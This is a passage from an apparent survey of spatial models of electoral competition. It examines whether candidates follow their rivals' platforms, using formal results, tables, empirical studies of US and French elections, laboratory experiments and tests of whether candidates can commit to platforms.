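R's best response is 2t_R − x. On an unlimited line there is no equilibrium, because L wants the platforms to sum to 2t_L and R wants them to sum to 2t_R. If platforms must lie between 0 and 1, at least one candidate ends up at 0 or 1. If the ideal points are 0.4 and 0.6, L stands at 0 and R at 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.9, R stands at 1 and L at 0.2, which gives L exactly the policy it wants.

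Two candidates can still have an equilibrium when both their responses fall. If we measure R's platform from right to left, both responses rise, so Tarski's theorem applies again. But when responses fall, each candidate becomes more extreme as the other does, instead of moderating.

In *A spatial model of political competition and proportional representation*, Ortuño-Ortín (1997) weights each platform by its share of the vote. The parties know where the voters stand, and voters choose the nearer platform even though the enacted policy may be neither platform. If F is the distribution of voters' ideal points, L's share is F(m), so L still loses votes by moving left. The earlier formula for the expected policy now gives the policy that is certain to take effect.

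The table compares the three rules for a party with an ideal point of 0.4. Platforms must lie between 0 and 1. Under the vote-weighted rule, voters are uniformly distributed over that range. When the winner takes all, the median voter's position is uniformly distributed over it and L has quadratic loss.

| R's platform | Winner's platform takes effect | Simple average | Vote-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
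| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.300 | 0.224 |
| 0.6 | 0.419 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.515 | 0 | 0 |

L follows R only when the winner's platform takes effect. Under the vote-weighted rule, L moves left faster than under the simple average because it also has to make up for lost votes. Once R is at 0.6 under that rule, L cannot bring the policy down to 0.4, so it moves to the left end of the line to get as close as possible.

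A party that can't reach its ideal policy minimises the vote-weighted average, just as a candidate with linear loss minimises the expected policy in the election game. Ortuño-Ortín's equilibrium platforms therefore match those found earlier for linear loss: 1/4 and 3/4 when the voter density is triangular on the interval from 0 to 1, and 0 and 1 when it is uniform. But here a party's ideal point doesn't limit how far it goes, so parties with ideal points of 0.4 and 0.6 still announce 1/4 and 3/4 in the triangular case. The enacted policy is 0.5 under both densities, since each party gets half the votes.

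Ortuño-Ortín accepts that real governments are not exact compromises of this sort, but finds it equally hard to believe that winning with 51 per cent of the vote is the same as winning with 90 per cent. Between exact compromise and full control by the winner, the direction of a party's response would depend on how much influence the loser keeps.

### When winning reveals information

Candidates may also disagree with their rivals or with voters because they have different information. *Candidate Opinions versus Voter Opinions* (McMurray 2025) studies an election in which everyone wants a policy as close as possible to the best one, but nobody knows where the best one is. Voters and candidates each receive a private signal about its location.

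A candidate's platform matters only if the candidate wins, so they should choose the platform that would be best given that voters preferred it. Winning from one side of the rival suggests that the best policy is on that side, so a platform only slightly to one side of the rival's tends to be too close to it. Copying the rival is never optimal. If the rival's platform is known, the candidate's expected payoff is "M shaped", with a peak on each side of that platform.

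A simplified version of the game shows how this affects L's response. Suppose the candidates have no signals, the electorate is so large that the better platform always wins, and the best policy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If L stands to the left of R, it wins when the best policy is below the midpoint m between the two platforms. The average best policy in those cases is m/2, so L's best platform on that side is x = m/2, which gives x = y/3, as in the baseline example. L's best platform to the right of R is (2 + y)/3. L prefers the left platform when R is to the right of 0.5 and the right platform when R is to the left of 0.5. L therefore moves right a third as far as R does, except when R passes 0.5 and L jumps left from 5/6 to 1/6.

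With private signals, the candidate doesn't know which platform the rival will choose. The candidate's payoff has a kink at every platform the rival might announce and a separate peak in each gap between them. Within a gap, the candidate's signal works rather like an ideal point. If two signals lead to platforms in the same gap, the signal further to the right leads to the platform further to the right, but this need not hold when the platforms are in different gaps.

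McMurray finds several equilibria numerically, including one in which one candidate overreacts to their signal and the other underreacts. In the equilibrium that seems most robust, one candidate stands on the left and the other on the right, almost regardless of their signals. A candidate may commit to a platform on the right while believing the best policy is far to the left. This is reasonable in a large election, because the voters together know much more than any one candidate and will choose the right-hand platform only if it is probably better.

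### Changing platforms at a cost

*Strategic flip-flopping in political competition* (Fournier, Grillo and Tsodikovich, 2023) models two office-motivated candidates who learn more about the voters during the campaign. They first choose platforms knowing only that the median voter's position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They then learn the exact position and may revise their platforms. A candidate who revises loses a fixed amount *c*, measured as a fraction of the value of winning, and voters penalise the revision by *a* times the square of the distance moved.

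After the news, the candidate closer to the median voter is the favourite. If the lead is large, the challenger cannot overturn it, and neither candidate moves. If the lead is small, the challenger can win by moving, but only if the favourite stays. The favourite then wants to match the challenger's choice to move or stay, and the challenger wants to avoid a match, so, as with valence, there is no pure equilibrium at this stage. The favourite moves with probability 1 − c and the challenger with probability c. Since c is less than one half, most revisions are small moves by favourites protecting their lead.

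Before the news, the candidates want to be close to the likely median, but they also want a lead large enough to make a revision unnecessary, which favours distance from the rival. If c is greater than 1/[1 + 4√(a(1 + a))], their payoffs imply that a candidate to the left of a rival at y does best at y/α, where α = √[(1 + a)/a].

For example, if a is 1/3, then α is 2, so the candidate moves half as far as the rival, but only while the rival is to the right of 0.5. As the rival crosses 0.5 from the left, the candidate's best platform drops from 0.75 to 0.25. The equilibrium platforms are 1/3 and 2/3, and a revision is worth considering only if the median voter turns out to be between 4/9 and 5/9. If voters penalise changes more heavily (a = 1), the candidates start closer together, at about 0.41 and 0.59.

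When the costs are below the threshold, each candidate wants to be as close as possible to the rival without sharing a platform, because if they shared one, both would revise and pay the cost after the news. Fournier and colleagues show that there is then no subgame-perfect equilibrium, which would require the candidates to behave optimally after the news as well. The abstract of the published version, *Strategic Flip-Flopping in Political Competition* (2025), again describes divergence when revisions are costly enough, followed by moderation during competitive campaigns.

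### Parties that want a secure share of power

Two parties with no policy preferences can also push each other apart. In Bonomi's *Divide and Diverge* (2026), the election divides political power between two identical parties, and each extra unit of power is worth less than the one before. Bonomi's reason is that a party gives its first positions of influence to the members who contribute the most, so a landslide mainly benefits less valuable members.

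An event such as a scandal or an economic downturn shifts all voters towards one party after the platforms are set. If the platforms are identical, that party wins every vote. If they differ, each party keeps some voters when the event hurts it but does not win all of them when the event helps it. Since a party values its first few votes more than its last few, both parties prefer to differ, and their platforms never converge.

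With voters on a line, quadratic loss and a uniformly distributed shock, a party has only two possible best responses, one to the left of the rival and one to the right. Each is a weighted average of voters' ideal points. For the left platform, a group's weight is what the party gains by adding that group after all the groups further left. Suppose three equally large groups have ideal points at 0, 0.5 and 1, power is proportional to votes, and the value of power to a party is the square root of its share. The two platforms are then about 0.303 and 0.697. If the value were proportional to the share, both would be at 0.5.

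Bonomi's payoff formula implies that a party chooses whichever of these two platforms is further from its rival. It therefore chooses 0.697 when its rival is left of 0.5 and 0.303 when its rival is right of 0.5. As the rival moves from left to right, the party stays at 0.697 until the rival crosses 0.5, then jumps left to 0.303, so its response never rises.

Sharper divisions among voters push the two platforms further apart. Both parties gain from the extra security, but voters may not. Bonomi also considers a government that averages the platforms in proportion to each party's power, as in Ortuño-Ortín's model. Because the parties do not care about policy, their responses stay the same, but each swing in popularity now moves the policy between the two platforms instead of leaving it unchanged.

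## What elections and experiments show about following the rival

Best responses are hard to observe because an election produces only one pair of platforms, and both candidates choose their platforms with the same voters in mind. To see whether a candidate follows the rival, a researcher has to work out what the same candidate would have done against a rival with a different platform.

### Parallel moves

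In 2009, James Adams and Zeynep Somer-Topcu used party manifestos to check whether parties move in the same direction over time. According to Schönenberger's *It Takes Two to Tango* (2024), they found that parties tend to shift in the same direction as their rivals did earlier.

Monotone best responses would produce this pattern, but so would a change that affects every party. Suppose L's ideal point is 0 and R's is 1, both have linear loss, and the median voter's position is uniform over an interval of length 0.4. Neither candidate then responds to the other, and each stands 0.2 from the centre of the interval. If the voters move right by 0.1 before the second election and R notices one election later than L, L moves right by 0.1 in the second election and R does the same in the third.

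| Election | Centre of the voters' interval | L's platform | R's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

R makes the same move as L one election later, so R seems to follow L, though both are following the voters. Using only the rivals' past shifts therefore doesn't solve the problem. Controlling for public opinion would help if researchers could measure it as well as the parties do. Schönenberger notes that the available controls are imperfect, and that changes in the economy could also explain the correlation.

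Schönenberger also cites a 2020 study by Tarik Abou-Chadi and Werner Krause with stronger evidence of causation. It found that after right-wing parties did well, mainstream parties took up anti-immigrant positions in their next manifestos. However, this is a response to a rival's success, while a best response in the election game is a response to the rival's position.

### A different opponent by chance

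*Keep Your Enemies Closer* (Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of common shocks by using elections in which chance largely decided each candidate's final opponent. The effect sizes below come from the working paper of the same name (Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues, 2023). The published article's abstract states the same conclusions for the same elections.

Di Tella and colleagues studied two countries where candidates campaign twice in one election. They collected about 9,000 campaign websites from US House races between 2002 and 2016, as they stood before and after the primaries, and about 57,000 manifestos from French parliamentary and local elections between 1958 and 2022. French candidates write a two-page manifesto before the first round, and those who reach the second round can write a new one. The state mails both to every registered voter.

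To place a text on a left-right scale, the researchers score each word. They take the word's average frequency in right-wing texts, subtract its average frequency in left-wing texts, and divide by the sum of the two. A word that only the left uses scores −1, and a word that the right uses three times as often as the left scores 0.5. They then average the scores of the words in a text and rescale the result. They calculate the word scores separately for each country and year, using only texts written before the first round or primary. Otherwise, candidates who borrowed the other side's words later in the campaign would make those words look neutral.

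As a measure of ideology, the website score is much better at telling the parties apart than at ranking the members of one party. Among winners of US House elections, its correlation with a standard score based on votes in Congress is 0.50, but the correlation is only 0.13 among Democrats and 0.16 among Republicans.

After the US primaries, the average candidate moved towards the centre by 0.33 standard deviations in one party and 0.42 in the other. This shift alone doesn't show that candidates were responding to their rivals, because the voters they had to win over changed at the same time.

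The main test is a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold. In France, the leader is the candidate who came first in the first round. In races where the second-placed candidate qualified for the next round and the third-placed one did not, the researchers compare those two candidates at the point where their votes were almost equal. In the United States, the leader is one party's candidate, and the other two are the winner and runner-up of a close primary in the opposing party. In both countries, the researchers measure how much closer the leader's text moved between rounds to the first-round text of each of the other two candidates.

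A shift in public opinion or a recession would affect the leader the same way whichever of the two qualified, so it can't explain why the leader moves closer to one than to the other. Copying a more popular platform can't explain it either, since the two had nearly the same number of votes.

Franck Riester, a centrist with a left-right score of 0.07, came first in the first round in a French constituency in 2022. A far-right candidate at 0.93 narrowly finished second, ahead of a left-wing candidate at −0.86. In the second round Riester's score rose to 0.30, which put him 0.23 closer to his far-right opponent and that much further from the eliminated left-wing candidate.

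### Why the test works in France and not in the United States

This comparison depends on where the leader starts. Riester was between the two possible opponents, so moving towards one meant moving away from the other. A Republican is usually to the right of both candidates in a Democratic primary. If the Republican moves left by 0.1, both gaps shrink by 0.1, so we can't tell from comparing them which candidate the Republican was responding to.

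Di Tella and colleagues therefore look separately at races in which the leader starts between the other two. For ideology, France has 312 such races and the United States has only 19, which is too few for an estimate. The table gives the extra convergence towards the actual opponent, in standard deviations.

| Measure | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology, all races | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
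| Ideology, leader in between | too few races | 0.46 |
| Complexity of language, leader in between | 0.46 (10% level) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Topics | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.26 (10% level) |
| Overall similarity of wording | 0.41 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Index of all four dimensions | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The French ideology estimate is the most directly relevant to the election game. Its standard error is 0.16, and it relies mainly on 186 races in which the second and third candidates were within about four percentage points of each other. It is the difference between two changes in distance, so it counts a single move by the leader twice, once as a move towards the opponent and once as a move away from the runner-up.

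The US index is larger than the French one, but it comes mostly from wording and from complexity, which combines sentence structure, the rarity of words and the variety of vocabulary, so it does not show whether US candidates follow each other to the left or right. *Moving toward the center* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the article for general readers, describes US politicians as rarely moving towards their opponent's ideology and links this to polarisation. With only 19 suitable races, the test cannot establish either claim. The shift towards the centre after primaries also brings candidates closer to their opponents, whatever its cause.

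### What the French result implies for best responses

The French leaders respond to which opponent they face. This doesn't establish a monotone best response, because the two possible opponents are on opposite sides of the leader. An earlier section showed that a policy-motivated candidate's best response always lies between their own ideal point and the rival's platform. A centrist should therefore move left against a left-wing rival and right against a right-wing one, even if single crossing fails.

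For example, suppose a candidate has quadratic loss and an ideal point of 0.5, and the median voter's position is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1.

| Rival's platform | Candidate's best response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 |
| 0.2 | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.510 |

A study that compared rivals at 0.2 and 0.8 would find that the candidate follows the rival. But when the rival moves from 0.8 to 1, the candidate moves back towards the centre. To learn the slope of the response, a researcher would have to compare two rival positions on the same side of the centre.

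The result doesn't settle the candidates' motives either. Di Tella and colleagues present it as a test of the mechanism behind the median voter theorem, in which candidates care only about winning and want to be as close to the rival as possible. But a policy-motivated centrist would also move towards the opponent. As they point out, the result does exclude complete convergence. If every candidate expected to end up at the median, the leader's position would not depend on which opponent had qualified.

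Schönenberger also questions the evidence from campaign texts. Candidates who argue with each other use each other's words, so their texts may become more alike even if neither candidate changes position.

### Extreme and moderate challengers

Schönenberger studies how members of the US House change their votes in Congress when the other party nominates an extremist instead of a moderate. This is the closest test of whether best responses are monotone, because it compares rivals on the same side.

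Most challengers have never voted in Congress, so Schönenberger infers their positions from their donors. Each donor gets the average voting score of the incumbents they have given money to, and each challenger gets the average score of their donors. The scores use only donations made before the primary, because donors may favour whoever wins it. Schönenberger calls the more extreme of the top two candidates in a primary the extremist and the other the moderate. Close primaries give incumbents an extremist or a moderate opponent more or less at random. The sample has 490 primaries for the chance to challenge an incumbent who was running again.

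Between the primary and the election, incumbents vote more moderately if their opponent is an extremist, by 0.25 standard deviations on Schönenberger's measure of extremism. They are also 6 to 8 per cent more likely to vote against their party on issues that divide the parties. So if a Republican challenger is further to the right, the Democratic incumbent moves right as well. Monotone best responses predict this shift, whereas candidates who know where the median voter stands move in the opposite direction.

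Retiring incumbents don't react to the other party's choice of nominee, which suggests that incumbents seeking reelection react to win votes. The reaction also appears only in competitive districts. One possible reason, based on the slope conditions, is that a policy-motivated candidate is most likely to follow the rival when the election is evenly balanced. A simpler explanation is that incumbents in safe seats gain little from moving.

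Schönenberger looks for two signs that the incumbents care about policy and finds neither. Incumbents don't react more strongly when the possible challengers' positions are further from their own, as they might if they feared an extremist's policies. Incumbents with personal roots in the district, who would have to live with the winner's decisions, don't react more strongly either.

The first of these checks is weaker than it seems, because a policy motive doesn't imply a stronger reaction to more distant challengers. In the earlier example with a normally distributed median voter and ideal points of 0 and 1, L cares only about policy, yet follows R when R is nearby and retreats when R is far away.

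Schönenberger favours an explanation based on the loss of core supporters, which the election game leaves out because everybody votes in it. If an incumbent stands too close to the challenger, these supporters may stay at home or vote for a third candidate. When the other party nominates an extremist, the incumbent can move towards the centre without looking too similar to the challenger, and win voters the extremist has abandoned. Consistent with this, incumbents react most when the more moderate of the two possible challengers is close to them. Under this explanation, candidates who care only about winning could also have monotone best responses.

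Di Tella and colleagues' estimates point the other way. Leaders' texts moved less towards the more extreme of two possible opponents, by 0.46 standard deviations in the United States and 0.24 in France. Neither estimate is statistically significant, and the index includes topics and style as well as ideology. Schönenberger's evidence is more relevant to platforms because votes in Congress are policy choices, but it covers only incumbents.

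Neither study gives the slope of a best response. Schönenberger measures challengers' positions from their donors and incumbents' positions from their votes, so dividing the incumbent's change by the challenger's would not show how far an incumbent moves for each unit that the rival moves.

### Candidates in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher can set the payoffs and the distribution of voters instead of estimating them. Early experiments rewarded subjects only for winning, and their platforms converged on the median. In 1993, Rebecca Morton paid subjects according to policy and left them uncertain about the median voter. Drouvelis and colleagues report that the platforms diverged, but by less than the theory predicts. Morton estimated that the subjects gave about 32 per cent weight to winning and 68 per cent to the policy payoff, as if they enjoyed winning for its own sake.

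Drouvelis and colleagues ran an experiment to test the theory of mixed motives from the previous section. Subjects played left-wing or right-wing candidates with linear loss and a prize for winning, and the median voter's position was uniformly distributed. The treatments varied the prizes and the amount of uncertainty to produce each type of equilibrium: both candidates at the centre, one on each side, both on the same side, and candidates choosing platforms at random.

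Suppose the median voter's position is uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. The first-order conditions from the previous section then imply that, without prizes, the candidates should stand at 0.25 and 0.75. If each has a prize of 0.5, both should stand at 0.5. With less uncertainty about the median voter's position, the platforms should be closer together even if the prizes stay the same.

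In every treatment, the median platforms of the left-wing and right-wing subjects converged to the equilibrium values. Subjects did most of their learning in the first ten elections and retained most of it when they switched sides. When both candidates had the same prize, individual choices also became less spread out over time. When the prizes differed, some subjects still chose platforms too close to the centre after sixty elections. In the treatment where the theory predicts random choice, the overall distribution of platforms was close to the predicted one.

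The differences between treatments were also in the predicted direction. More uncertainty pushed platforms apart, larger prizes for both candidates brought them together, and a larger prize for only one put both on the same side of the median. The distance between a platform and the median did not depend on the subjects' ideal points. This supports the result, which Roemer found peculiar, that ideal points cancel out under linear loss.

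But the experiment provides little evidence about whether candidates follow their rivals. With linear loss and uniform beliefs, a candidate's best platform again doesn't depend on the rival's as long as the two platforms differ, so subjects could reach those equilibria without responding to a small move by their rival.

Quadratic payoffs would make a better test. In the baseline example, L's best response is one third of R's position, so an experimenter could have a computer play R, vary R's platform and measure the slope of the subjects' responses. The experimenter could then replace the uniform distribution with a normal one with a small standard deviation, to see whether subjects who are well ahead retreat as R becomes more extreme.

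### What happens without commitment

All the theory so far assumes that the winner carries out the announced platform. Rodríguez and Zambrano propose a way to test this assumption with data on preferences and policies.

Without commitment, the candidates in effect stand at their ideal points, so the expected policy is

F(m)t_L + [1 − F(m)]t_R, with m = (t_L + t_R)/2.

If t_L rises by a small amount d, the expected policy changes by

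F(m)d − f(m)(t_R − t_L)d/2.

It falls when the second term, which comes from L winning more often, is larger. This can happen when L is so extreme that it rarely wins. As shown earlier, L would never stay at such a position under commitment.

Rodríguez and Zambrano illustrate this with the triangular density on the interval from 0 to 1. While m is at most 0.5, F(m) is 2m² and f(m) is 4m, and the change in the expected policy simplifies to

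(t_L + t_R)(3t_L − t_R)d/2.

This is negative when t_L is below t_R/3. That threshold is exact for t_R up to 0.75. When t_R is higher, the midpoint passes the peak of the density before t_L reaches t_R/3. For t_R = 0.6, the table compares the expected policy without commitment to the expected policy in the equilibrium with commitment and quadratic loss.

| L's ideal point | Without commitment | With commitment |
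|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.478 | 0.455 |
| 0.2 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| 0.3 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

As L's ideal point moves to the right, the expected policy always rises with commitment, as the earlier theorem implies, but without commitment it falls until L's ideal point reaches 0.2. An L with an ideal point of 0 loses 82 per cent of the time, so a more moderate successor would move the expected policy to the left by winning more often.

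Rodríguez and Zambrano use this to reinterpret some famous defeats, such as George McGovern's in 1972 and Mario Vargas Llosa's in 1990. They argue that a moderate platform would not have helped these candidates, because nobody would have believed it. The usual view is that they misjudged the voters.

### The proposed test and its limits

Rodríguez and Zambrano suggest testing whether policy moves in the opposite direction to candidates' preferences by regressing enacted policies on platforms. Because candidates choose their platforms in response to each other, the regression would use survey measures of politicians' or constituents' preferences as instruments, meaning variables that affect policy only through the platforms. A negative relationship would suggest that candidates are stuck at positions they would like to leave.

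We could infer much less from a positive relationship. If the median voter's position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected policy without commitment changes by t_L·d, which is never negative. The regression would then show a positive relationship whether or not candidates could commit.

A negative relationship could also have other causes. The loss function may violate log-supermodularity. In the earlier election with three equilibria, L's platform in the largest equilibrium moves left when L's ideal point moves right. R follows, and the inequalities that proved the theorem imply that the expected policy moves left too, even though both candidates can commit. If single crossing fails instead, R may move left in response to a more moderate L. When L's loss is nearly linear, L's own move hardly changes the expected policy, so R's move might outweigh it. The candidates could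 also switch from a higher equilibrium to a lower one just as L becomes more moderate.

If people react against the policy in force, a left-wing government makes survey answers more right-wing, and the negative relationship runs from policy to preferences. Constituents' preferences are also a doubtful instrument because they determine where the median voter is. When constituents move right, both candidates have more reason to move right, or the right wins more often. Either effect would push the estimate upwards and could hide a lack of commitment. Rodríguez and Zambrano add that their approach does not directly cover elections in which one candidate has a large valence advantage.

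Rodríguez and Zambrano do not run the regression, and nobody else appears to have run it. The closest evidence is a 2015 finding by Andrew Hall, which Schönenberger describes. When a party narrowly nominates an extremist for the US House, the district's later voting record in Congress shifts towards the other party, because extremists are more likely to lose. This is the negative relationship Rodríguez and Zambrano have in mind, and the focus on close primaries makes reverse causation unlikely. But Schönenberger treats moderates as having a valence advantage over extremists. If extremist nominees are also weaker candidates for reasons other than their positions, they could lose more often even when voters believe their promises.

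### A different test of commitment

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2002), in *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, test whether candidates can commit to platforms by asking whether their positions depend on their chances of winning. If candidates can commit, a change in a party's popularity should generally move both platforms. It should move neither if they cannot, because each candidate would then enact their own ideal point if elected.

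One study uses close elections to the US House from 1946 to the mid-1990s to test whether candidates adjust their positions to their chances of winning. A party that barely wins a seat has a better chance of holding it next time, for reasons that have little to do with the district's voters. Suppose a narrow Democratic win, compared with a narrow Republican one, raises the Democrats' chance of winning the next election by 40 percentage points, and Democrats' voting scores are 50 points more liberal than Republicans'. If positions are fixed, the district's average score after the next election should be 20 points more liberal (40% of 50) following the narrow Democratic win. If candidates also adjust their positions to the new odds, the difference should not be exactly 20.

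Lee and colleagues find results consistent with candidates holding fixed positions. Members who barely won their seats voted along party lines just as much as those who won by a landslide. They conclude that politicians have real difficulty making credible promises.

The predicted movement under commitment may be small, though, and its direction depends on why a party has become more popular. If voters shift left, both platforms move left, but in the previous section's valence example, L's advantage moves both platforms right. Incumbents might benefit from both kinds of change, and the effects could partly cancel. Another possible explanation for the finding, suggested by Schönenberger, is that incumbents adjusted their positions straight after the first election because they already expected an advantage in the next one.

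The incumbents in Schönenberger's study change their votes when the challenger changes, which is hard to explain if House members can only vote according to their ideal points. Incumbents may be able to commit to a limited extent by casting moderate votes that voters can see before the election. A challenger who has never held office has no such votes. Neither study tests whether voters believe a challenger's promises.
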